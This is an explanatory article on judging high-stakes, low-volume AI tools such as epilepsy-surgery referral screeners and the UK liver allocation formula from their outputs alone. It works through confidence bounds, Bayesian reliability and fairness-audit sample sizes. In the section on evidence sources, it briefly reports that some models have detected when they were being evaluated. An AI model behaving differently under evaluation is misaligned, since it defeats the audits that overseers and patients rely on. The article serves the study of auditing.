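# Judging AI systems by their outputs when decisions are few and the stakes are high

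## What is output-only auditing, and when is a deployment too small for it?

An audit of an AI system is a systematic evaluation against criteria fixed beforehand in a law, an industry standard or the maker's own claims. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define the term similarly and add that an audit can examine what a system has done or what it would do. An output-only audit uses a system's outputs and their consequences, but not its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), internal computations, code or training data. Auditors often have no alternative because, as *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes, outsiders frequently cannot inspect a model's parameters, training data or decision logic.

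Judging an AI system by its outputs works well when it informs hundreds of thousands of decisions, because even rare errors then occur often enough to count. Some systems inform only a few hundred high-stakes decisions a year, such as whether a patient has brain surgery. A serious fault in such a system can last for years without producing enough cases to count.

Some people would not accept an output-only exercise as an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include deep access to non-public information in their definition of auditing. But they are writing about companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and they exclude organisations that only use such models. They expect separate assessments of deployments in particular high-risk settings, and a hospital with a specialist tool needs one of these.

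Two different organisations usually hold the evidence. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for private use. The provider has the model, while the deployer has the patients' files and so is most likely to know how things turned out. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an auditor may need access to both.

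### Three sources of evidence

An output-only audit judges an AI system using only its deployment record and the auditor's tests. The deployment record is the log of the system's decisions in real use, with their outcomes where known. An auditor's test is an input that the auditor picks or constructs and feeds to the system to see its output. The audit excludes internal inspection, which means examining the system's weights, internal computations, code or training data.

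The auditing literature instead mostly classifies audits by how far the auditor can see into the system. The usual scheme comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

| Level of access | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal quantities, such as the probabilities behind an answer |
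| White-box | See all weights and internal computations, and retrain the model experimentally |
| Outside-the-box | Read documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own evaluations |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides the scale more finely, moving inwards from the output one layer of the network at a time. The level of access auditors get depends largely on who they are. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists white-box access as typical for a company's own staff, grey-box for trusted third parties and black-box for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, which is compatible with Cen and Alur's view that it is the minimum every auditor should have.

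The deployment record is hard to place in this scheme. Casper and colleagues put "deployment details" outside the box, along with documentation, whereas Cen and Alur count watching the scores a hiring algorithm gives real applicants as black-box access. For a system with few decisions, the difference between watching and testing matters more than the category of access. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools make this distinction. According to Cen and Alur, the rules call data from actual use "historical data" and all other data "test data".

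Controlled tests and the record of real use can't replace each other. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that controlled tests miss much of the variety of real use, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. The record, however, contains only situations that have already come up.

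### An invented example

Suppose that a tool reads the files of patients with a rare condition and advises whether to refer each one for surgery. Thirty hospitals use the tool, and each makes 200 of these decisions a year. Ten percent of patients belong to group B, which might be an ethnic minority or people with an unusual form of the condition. The rest belong to group A. A failure is a decision not to refer a patient who should have been referred. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the 1 percent in the table below.

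The failure rate is the probability that any one decision is a failure. It covers all decisions, including those about patients who should not have surgery, for whom this kind of failure is impossible. Medical papers more often report sensitivity, the share of patients needing surgery whom the tool identifies. The two figures can look very different. If one patient in five needs surgery and the tool misses one in twenty of those, its sensitivity is 95 percent and its failure rate is 1 percent.

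| | Decisions a year | Expected failures a year, at a failure rate of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital, all patients | 200 | 2 |
| One hospital, group B | 20 | 0.2 |
| 30 hospitals, all patients | 6,000 | 60 |
| 30 hospitals, group B | 600 | 6 |

An expected 0.2 failures a year is about one failure every five years. The example also assumes that someone eventually recognises every failure. That is optimistic, because, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, the right answers for deployed systems may come late or never.

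### Rates, samples and false alarms

The failure rate depends on the tool and its patients, and nobody observes it directly. A hospital sees only a sample, here one year's 200 decisions, and samples vary by luck. If the true rate is 1 percent at all 30 hospitals, which use the same tool, about four will see no failures in a given year, and one or two will see five or more.

An upper confidence bound expresses this looseness as a number. At the usual 95 percent confidence, it is the highest failure rate that would produce a record as good as this one at least 5 percent of the time.

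A recent study shows why the bound matters. *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models* (Fennig, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports on six language models that read the notes of 94 epilepsy patients at an Israeli hospital and flagged those eligible for a surgical evaluation. The models' majority vote missed no eligible patients, and the paper reports a sensitivity of 1.00, with a 95 percent interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The interval has no width because the researchers computed it by randomly resampling the same cases thousands of times, and resampling cases without a miss can never produce a miss. But the study had at most 29 eligible patients, and with no misses among 29, the upper confidence bound on the share of eligible patients missed is nearly 10 percent.

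Auditors also need a rule for when to act, and any such rule can go wrong in two ways. Suppose everyone has agreed to tolerate a 1 percent failure rate, and the auditor investigates any hospital with five or more failures in a year. A hospital where the tool fails at exactly the agreed rate still has about a 5 percent chance of being investigated, which would be a false alarm. Across 30 hospitals, the auditor should expect one or two false alarms every year.

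The other error is to miss a real problem. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. If the failure rate at one hospital has doubled to 2 percent, the five-failure rule has a power of about 37 percent in a given year, so it misses the problem in nearly two years out of three. Lowering the threshold to four failures would raise the power but would also cause more false alarms, and with 200 decisions no threshold keeps both errors rare. Cen and Alur compare the choice to legal procedure, where a presumption places the burden of proof on one side.

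Power also matters when an audit finds no problem. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Pipelines for Clinical Practice*, Kanbar, Wissel and colleagues (2022) describe a tool at a children's hospital in Cincinnati that flags candidates for epilepsy surgery. They found no statistically significant effect of race, gender or primary language on its scores, and concluded that these factors did not bias the tool. That conclusion is only as strong as the comparison's power to detect a bias large enough to matter.

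### How small is too small?

Whether a deployment is too small depends on the question being asked, so no fixed number of decisions marks the boundary. If the invented tool wrongly withheld every second referral, one hospital would know within weeks. The same hospital could go years without noticing a rise in the error rate from 1 to 2 percent, and it has even fewer cases to go on for group B. A low-volume deployment is therefore one with so few decisions that the harm of concern could go statistically undetected for years.

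The Cincinnati hospital has tools at both ends of the range. Kanbar and colleagues describe a second tool, which screens emergency patients for clinical trials in a service with 170,000 visits a year. At one decision per visit, that service reaches 200 decisions in under half a day. If 1 percent of decisions were failures, there would be about 33 failures a week. Doubling that rate would produce about 65, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

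The epilepsy tool is close to the invented example. Every week it scores patients who still have seizures and have not had a surgical work-up, and it messages the doctor who is about to see a likely candidate for surgery. The clinic has over 6,400 patients, so the software produces plenty of scores. But the hospital performs only about 50 epilepsy operations a year, and the number of surgical patients in the tool's training set grew from 102 to 195 over three and a half years. The audit is limited by the number of patients for whom the grave error was possible and the right answer is known, not by how often the software runs.

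Donor organ allocation is another such use. Since March 2018 the UK has offered livers from brain-dead donors mainly to named patients. A formula called the Transplant Benefit Score ranks those with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict survival with and without the transplant, and the score is the difference. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 1,134 new registrations on the UK list in the year to March 2025, including 161 adults with liver cancer outside the super-urgent category.

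Even those numbers overstate the available evidence, because the system keeps changing. In September 2019 an untested change got into the scheme and altered how many patients came up as named candidates for eight days. At its average pace, the scheme handles about 18 livers from brain-dead donors in that time. The service updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 and switched off one factor in May 2023. To judge the current formula, an auditor has to start counting again after each change.

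### What low volume does to auditors' tests

After 200 decisions, the deployment record contains only 200 cases for auditors to examine, but low volume doesn't limit their own tests in the same way. An auditor with access to the hypothetical tool could run 10,000 made-up patients through it without waiting for real ones.

Useful test cases are also scarce, because the patient must be realistic and somebody must know the right answer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that the auditor has to generate cases when the target use has not yet supplied any data. If the generator only approximates the real population, the auditor may find a group for whom the system fails and still not know whether that group is common enough to matter. Establishing the right answers also takes expert time. In the study by Fennig and colleagues, two neurologists reviewed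 every file by hand, and three discussed the unclear ones. For a rare condition, both the files and the neurologists who can review them are scarce.

### Why few people is not the same as little harm

Deciding which AI systems to examine first requires an estimate of how often each one fails, and small deployments lack that estimate. A regulator short of staff might reasonably start with systems that affect millions of people, since a tool used on 200 patients a year can harm at most 200, but the severity of harm matters as well as the number of people affected. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it counts a single death as a serious incident. In epilepsy, the harm from a withheld referral is mostly lost time. Kanbar and colleagues cite average waits from first seizure to surgery of seven years for children and 20 for adults, and each withheld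 referral adds to the wait.

Software errors also tend to repeat. Thirty doctors who misjudge patients will probably misjudge different ones, but one tool used in 30 hospitals can fail the same kind of patient in all of them. Staff at each hospital may see only two such cases a year and not notice a pattern.

Something like this happened with the liver formula. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, found that in its first three years it rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer. Those patients left the waiting list through death or deterioration 1.58 times as often as patients with chronic liver disease alone (95 percent interval 1.22 to 2.06). Cancer patients might do worse under any scheme, so that figure alone does not show that the formula was at fault. But when the researchers added cancer to simulated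 patients with liver disease, their chance of an offer fell, because the formula predicted that cancer would lengthen their survival without a transplant. By NHS Blood and Transplant's count, only 520 adults with liver cancer joined the non-urgent list nationwide over those three years. The formula may have a similar problem with age. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, describe some younger patients as seemingly unable to get a liver however ill they were.

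False alarms also harm patients. A hospital that switches off a working referral tool because of an unlucky year goes back to a system in which eligible patients can be overlooked. In Fennig and colleagues' study, neurologists judged 29 patients eligible for surgery, and the notes of 13 showed no sign that anyone had ever considered it.

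## What does a record without failures show about safety?

Suppose one of the 30 hospitals in the invented example goes a year, or 200 decisions, without the tool wrongly withholding a referral. That is the best possible record after one year, and the hospital's staff would probably conclude that the tool is safe. Whether the record justifies that conclusion depends on how often an unsafe tool would have the same record by luck.

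### The bound after a clean record

If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n decisions in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 percent, 200 decisions in a row go well about 13 percent of the time, so a record that long without failures is weak evidence against that rate. At a failure rate of 2 percent, such a record occurs less than one time in 50.

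After n decisions without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 200 such decisions, the bound is 1.49 percent. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

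The same equation gives the number of clean decisions needed to support a claim. Supporting a failure rate of at most 1 percent takes 299 clean decisions, or a year and a half at one hospital. Supporting a rate of at most 0.1 percent takes 2,995 (3,000 by the rule of three), or 15 years. The 1.5 percent bound from one clean year means that a tool with a higher failure rate would have had such a year less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1.5 percent.

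One failure considerably raises the auditor's upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is now the rate at which a record would have one failure or none 5 percent of the time, which is about 4.7/n for long records.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 200 decisions | Decisions needed to support 1 percent | Decisions needed to support 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 percent | 299 | 2,995 |
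| 1 | 2.35 percent | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 3.1 percent | 628 | 6,294 |

A hospital that hoped to show a failure rate below 1 percent after 299 decisions, but sees one failure, has to wait for another 174 decisions, which takes more than ten months.

Drug safety specialists have used the rule of three for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first came up in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. The rule also works for subgroups. In the invented example, one hospital makes 20 decisions a year for group B, so a year without failures still leaves failure rates of up to 14 percent possible.

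The 95 percent confidence level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula over the rule of three because it works at any confidence level. At 99 percent confidence, the hospital's clean year supports a failure rate of at most 2.3 percent, and at 80 percent confidence, 0.8 percent.

The rule is most useful for events that would rarely happen without the drug or system being tested. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller and calculates that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would support a rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients in a group that size to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. An auditor who counted deaths among surgical candidates, instead of wrongly withheld referrals, would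 have the same difficulty.

A record without failures is also evidence of safety only if people were looking for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they followed and for how long. If staff at the invented hospital would recognise only half of all failures, then after a year without a recognised failure the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, twice the usual bound.

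### From a failure rate to the next patients

A hospital deciding whether to keep the tool wants to know how it will perform on next year's patients. One way to forecast this is Bayesian inference, which starts with beliefs about the failure rate, expressed as probabilities and called a prior, and updates them with the record. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. After n decisions without a failure, the chance that the next m are also free of failures is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

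After 200 decisions without a failure, the hospital has a 201/401 chance, about even, of another clean year of 200 decisions. For a 95 percent chance, it would need a record of 3,799 clean decisions, which would take 19 years. If the other 29 hospitals adopted the tool based on this one record, the chance of a clean year across all 30 would be 201/6,201, about 3 percent.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same even odds for software that runs continuously. An observer who starts with no useful beliefs and watches a program run for some time without failure should give it a 50 percent chance of running that long again without failure. Someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure.

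These odds are pessimistic partly because of the uniform prior, which implies before the first decision that the tool will get half of all decisions wrong. Nobody would believe that of a tool that a hospital had agreed to use. The rule of three gives a forecast without any prior. If the failure rate is at most 3/n, the expected number of failures in the next m decisions is at most 3m/n, which is below one only when n is greater than 3m. The clean record therefore has to be about three times as long as the period being forecast. That is 600 clean decisions for next year's 200 at one hospital, and 18,000 for a year at all 30 hospitals, which one hospital would take 90 years to collect.

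### How long would testing take?

Engineers faced this problem earlier with flight software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined how long it would take to show by testing alone that such software is safe enough. They used a common requirement in their field, that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. The first failure would therefore take an average of 1.1 million years to appear in a test of one copy, or 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies running at once. A sound conclusion would take even longer, because a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

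Butler and Finelli also worked out the test time for systems that receive inputs less often. The requirement stays the same, and each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a second | 114,000 years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
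| Once a month | 16 days |

The times shrink because the requirement applies to hours of operation. A system that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so each may have only a tiny chance of failure. A system that receives one input a month will usually have none in ten hours, so the tester can allow a much higher failure rate per input. The number of tests required falls from 360 trillion to about 14 million.

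This seems encouraging for low-volume deployments, since a tool that makes 200 decisions a year falls between the last two rows, but Butler and Finelli were wary of it for two reasons. Slow systems usually spend longer on each input, so a tenth of a second is optimistic. Someone also has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than producing it.

When a medical tool is tested, checking its answers takes nearly all the time. If a specialist needs half an hour to settle the right answer for one patient, checking 3,000 test patients, enough to support a failure rate of 0.1 percent, would take 1,500 hours. Running the tool on those patients would take five minutes at a tenth of a second each. For 14 million patients, the checking would take nearly 4,000 working years. *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) observed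 that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubt had moved to whether the test set-up and the means of checking answers could be trusted.

### Why better models don't solve the problem

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that cleverer statistics mostly cannot get more out of a short record. Their evidence came from the most developed models they had, which predict how reliable a program becomes as engineers find and fix its faults. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure grew as engineers removed faults. But the total testing time grew faster, from 22 times that estimate after 40 failures to 70 times after 130, so each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing than the last.

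Littlewood and Strigini point out that faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Even a perfect model would have trouble predicting such rare failures from a short record, because the record contains hardly any information about them.

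Evidence from outside a product's own record helps less than one might expect. If a provider's previous five products all proved reliable enough, and the auditor starts with no view of the provider's methods, the chance that the sixth will be reliable enough too is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86 percent. This calculation assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software. A good track record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but they judged that the improvement was not dramatic.

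Another idea is to let several systems vote, as Fennig and colleagues did with their six language models. If three referral tools each failed on 1 percent of decisions, independently of one another, a majority would be wrong on only about 0.03 percent. Butler and Finelli doubted that software failures are independent. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder for every version. If the three tools fail on the same unusual patients, voting doesn't reduce errors. Confirming the 0.03 percent rate from outcomes would also take about 10,000 decisions without a failure, or 50 years at one hospital.

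A modest record can still be useful, because not every use needs an aircraft's level of safety. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. In the invented example, if one patient in five needs surgery, a year's record includes about 40 such patients, and no misses among them supports a miss rate of at most 7 percent. If doctors currently overlook nearly half of such patients, as the notes in Fennig and colleagues' study suggested, one year without a miss is good evidence that the tool overlooks fewer, but poor evidence that it almost never fails. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

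### Starting from partial beliefs

A short record carries little information, so the auditor's prior beliefs strongly affect the conclusion. Evidence such as the provider's test results or internal inspection may support those beliefs well, but it rarely justifies an exact probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for auditors who can defend only a few statements about the rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes its basic form, which applies to the referral tool as follows.

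1. The auditor writes down only what the evidence supports. Here, the auditor is 75 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent, and has no view on how the remaining 25 percent is spread over higher rates.
2. The auditor fixes the claim to test, for instance that the failure rate is at most 1 percent.
3. Infinitely many priors fit the auditor's belief. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the record is in. For a clean record, this worst prior puts the whole 75 percent at exactly 0.1 percent, where a good tool is least likely to stay clean. It puts the other 25 percent just above 1 percent, where a bad tool is most likely to look good.
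4. The auditor updates this worst prior with the record. After n clean decisions, confidence in the claim is 0.75 × 0.999^n divided by the sum of 0.75 × 0.999^n and 0.25 × 0.99^n.

After 200 clean decisions the result is 94.8 percent. Any other prior that fits the auditor's stated belief would give at least as much confidence, so a critic has to attack the belief itself, or the assumption that decisions are independent. The belief matters a great deal:

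| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 0.1 percent | Clean decisions needed for 95 percent confidence that it is at most 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 569 |
| 50 percent | 326 |
| 75 percent | 204 |
| 90 percent | 83 |

An auditor who starts at 90 percent needs five months of decisions without a failure at one hospital, and one who starts at 10 percent needs almost three years. A provider therefore has an interest in arguing for a high starting figure. The method at least makes the figure explicit, so others can dispute it.

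Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, apply the same idea to forecasts. In one example, they calculate how many cases would justify a 99 percent chance that the next 46 uses are free of failure. At the invented hospital, 46 decisions is about 12 weeks' work. They first used the uniform prior. Then they kept only the probability it gives to each of three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, from there up to one in 10,000, and anything higher. The worst prior could spread the probability within each range in whatever way most damaged the forecast.

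| Failures seen | Total cases needed, uniform prior | Total cases needed, worst compatible prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With no failures, the worst prior requires about ten times as many cases as the uniform prior, or 234 years at one hospital instead of 23. The difference comes entirely from the uniform prior's even spread, for which the auditor had no evidence. The larger figures are not a general standard, because the three facts place 99.99 percent of the probability on failure rates above one in 10,000, and an auditor with evidence of a low rate would start from a more favourable prior.

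In the four-step example, a single failure would reduce the auditor's confidence to zero, and no number of later clean decisions would restore it. This is because a belief that the failure rate is "at most 0.1 percent" allows the rate to be exactly zero, so the worst prior can put the whole 75 percent on a perfect tool, which the failure has ruled out. Salako and Muhammad explain that to avoid this, the auditor needs evidence that the tool is very reliable but not perfect. It should be easy to argue that a tool that learned from data is imperfect.

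After a failure, the provider will usually want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. If the failure comes at the 1,000th case, an auditor with a uniform prior who starts again needs 4,602 clean cases from there, while one who keeps the record needs more than 8,000. Even assuming that the fix changed nothing may be too optimistic, since a bad fix can make the software worse.

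The kind of failure matters as well as the number. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. An assessor reaches 95 percent confidence after a clean run and then sees one failure. If the log doesn't give the type of failure, a longer clean run restores the confidence. If it does, and the assessor has set a minimum only for the two failure rates combined, no clean run is long enough to restore it, because the worst prior can be one in which a good monitor never fails that way. Vague logs can therefore make a system look safer than detailed ones would. Confidence can recover if the assessor has evidence for a separate minimum for each type. A hospital should therefore log wrongly withheld and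 wrongly offered referrals separately, and its auditor should form a view on each.

### When failures come in runs

The figures so far assume that decisions are independent, meaning that one outcome doesn't affect the next. Real cases are often related. A hospital may see several similar patients in a row, or one doctor may write most of the notes that the tool reads. In an extreme case, 200 decisions might consist of 50 groups of four near-identical patients, with the tool either right about all four patients in a group or wrong about all four. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would give as much information, is then 50, and the upper bound after a year without failures rises from 1.5 to 5.8 percent.

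The auditor rarely knows how strongly each outcome depends on the one before. Salako and Zhao account for this dependence by adding one quantity to their model, the probability that a failure directly follows another. If that probability is higher than the overall failure rate, both failures and successes tend to cluster. At the extreme, the first outcome repeats forever. A tool with a 2 percent failure rate would then have a 98 percent chance of a clean record of any length, and the auditor would learn nothing after the first case.

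Even a slight suspicion of clustering can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system that cannot be entirely free of faults completes 100,000 runs without failure. Assuming the runs are independent, the upper bound at 99 percent confidence is 0.0047 percent. If the assessor sees a 0.35 percent chance that the runs are positively correlated, the bound rises to 10 percent.

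A longer clean record doesn't necessarily raise confidence that a system is safe. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that conservative confidence first rises with the number of clean tests, then peaks and falls towards zero. The referral tool would show the same pattern. If the auditor who was 75 percent confident beforehand also sees a 5 percent chance that outcomes cluster, confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 percent peaks at about 90 percent after some 360 clean decisions. It falls to 43 percent after 3,000.

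Good results can count against a tool because one with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would have only a 5 percent chance of making 3,000 decisions in a row without a failure. A bad tool whose successes come in an unbroken run would have a 99 percent chance, so it becomes the better explanation. This result depends on the worst prior, under which the good tool's failure rate cannot be below 0.1 percent. If the auditor could instead start out 75 percent confident that the tool had no faults, confidence would keep rising, but only to about 94 percent. Salako and Zhao also show that a few failures can eventually help, because they rule out an unbreakable run of successes.

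A very long clean record should still make an auditor suspicious. Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary explanations: the cases were unusually easy, or whoever checked the answers missed the failures. The referral tool might have met no patients with the unusual form of the condition, or nobody may have followed up the patients it turned down. More clean decisions of the same kind can't rule out either explanation, but an auditor can test both by checking which patients are in the record and how the hospital learned what happened to them.

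## How many decisions does it take to detect unequal treatment?

A tool can have a low failure rate overall and still treat one group worse than another. To check, an auditor compares the two groups' failure rates, and the comparison can't be more precise than the less certain rate. In the invented example, the less certain rate is always group B's, because each hospital sees only 20 group B patients a year.

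### Ways to measure a disparity

Suppose the tool refers 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. (Only one patient in five needs surgery, but specialists examine every referred patient again before operating.) The difference in selection rates is then 10 percentage points, and the ratio is 40/50, or 0.8.

Both figures depend only on what the tool decided, but error rates also depend on what the right decision was. The false negative rate is the share of patients needing surgery whom the tool doesn't refer. The false positive rate is the share of patients not needing surgery whom it does refer.

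| What the auditor compares between groups | Patients who count | Group B patients who count, per hospital and year |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, as a difference or a ratio | Everyone | 20 |
| False negative rates | Those who need surgery | 4 |
| False positive rates | Those who don't need surgery | 16 |

Selection rates and error rates can lead to different conclusions about whether a tool treats two groups equally. If group B's form of the condition less often calls for surgery, a tool that made no mistakes would refer a smaller share of group B. A tool that referred patients by coin toss would, on average, select both groups at the same rate, but it would be useless. Error rates are closer to what matters to a patient, but each error-rate comparison uses only some of the recorded decisions.

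### One hospital's year

Suppose one hospital's auditor compares selection rates after a year, with 180 patients from group A and 20 from group B. The observed gap will differ from the true 10 points by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that difference, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5/180 + 0.4 × 0.6/20, or 11.6 points. This is larger than the true gap. Nearly all of the error comes from group B, whose term in the sum is almost nine times as large as group A's.

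The usual significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the groups have equal rates. The auditor rejects it only if equal rates would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one less than 5 percent of the time. The observed gap therefore has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 23 points. A true gap of 10 points will look that large only about 14 percent of the time, so the test has a power of 14 percent and the auditor would miss the disparity in about six years out of seven.

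In a year when the auditor does find the gap against group B, the estimate will be more than twice the true figure, because only a gap of 23 points or more counts as significant. The gap measured the next year will probably be much smaller, and the hospital may conclude that the problem has gone away.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* makes this limit explicit.

This 2026 paper calculates, for each group size, the smallest share of refusals that would count as evidence of bias. In the hypothetical hospital, where the tool refers half of group A, it would have to turn down at least 15 of the 20 group B patients to meet that threshold.

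### The sample-size formula

The same reasoning gives the number of patients an auditor needs. The true gap has to be 1.96 standard errors to reach the threshold at all, and then luck would still pull the observed gap below it half the time. Another 0.84 standard errors reduces that chance to 20 percent, which gives the conventional power of 80 percent. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, turn this into a formula for two groups of unequal size. For selection rates it is:

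n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a)/q + b(1 − b)/(1 − q)] / (d − t)²

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Total number of patients needed | |
| z₁ | Protection against false alarms | 1.96, for 5 percent |
| z₂ | Protection against missing a real gap | 0.84, for 80 percent power |
| a, b | Selection rates of groups A and B | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| q | Group A's share of the patients | 0.9 |
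| d | The true gap that the auditor wants to be able to detect | 0.1 |
| t | The gap that the auditor is willing to tolerate | 0 |

The variances, a(1 − a) and b(1 − b), measure how much a single decision varies. They are largest at a rate of 50 percent, where the outcome is hardest to guess.

With these values, n is about 2,102 patients, 211 of them in group B. One hospital would take ten and a half years to see that many. An auditor who looked only for harm to group B, and ignored any gap in its favour, could replace 1.96 with 1.64. That would lower the number of group B patients needed to 166, which would still take more than eight years.

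Adding more group A patients would hardly help, because the test would need 189 patients from group B even if the auditor knew group A's rate exactly. With equal numbers from each group, 385 of each would be enough, or 770 in total instead of 2,102. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split is proportional to how much decisions vary within each group, which here means almost equal numbers. But an auditor working from a deployment record can't choose the split, because it depends on which patients came to the hospital.

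The size of the gap matters most, because the formula squares it:

| Group B's referral rate (group A's is 50 percent) | Power after one year at one hospital | Group B patients needed for 80 percent power | Time at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | 7 percent | 865 | 43 years |
| 40 percent | 14 percent | 211 | 10.5 years |
| 30 percent | 45 percent | 47 | 2.4 years |
| 20 percent | 87 percent | 17 | 10 months |

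One hospital can therefore detect a tool that refers group B less than half as often as group A, but few smaller disparities. If it tolerates a gap of up to 5 points and wants to show that the true gap of 10 points exceeds this limit, d − t falls by half and the hospital needs four times as many patients, including 841 from group B.

An error rate covers only some patients, such as those who need surgery, so the variance has to be divided by their share of all patients. Singh and colleagues tested a model that predicts income from US survey data. Checking whether it recognised high earners equally well in two groups took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates. The increase is larger when the error rate covers a smaller share of people. Suppose the referral tool misses 5 percent of the group A patients who need surgery and 15 percent of those in group B. This gap is also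 10 points, and detecting it takes about 105 group B patients who need surgery. That is half as many as for the selection rates, because decisions vary less when errors are rare. But a hospital sees only four such patients a year, so collecting them takes 26 years.

All these figures assume a single test on a date fixed beforehand. Testing repeatedly as cases arrive requires different methods, and the formula becomes unreliable for groups of just a few people.

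### The four-fifths rule

Many auditors skip these calculations and use a rule of thumb from American employment law. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines make an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the law, and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Software developers, however, use the ratio well beyond hiring, as a general measure of fairness.

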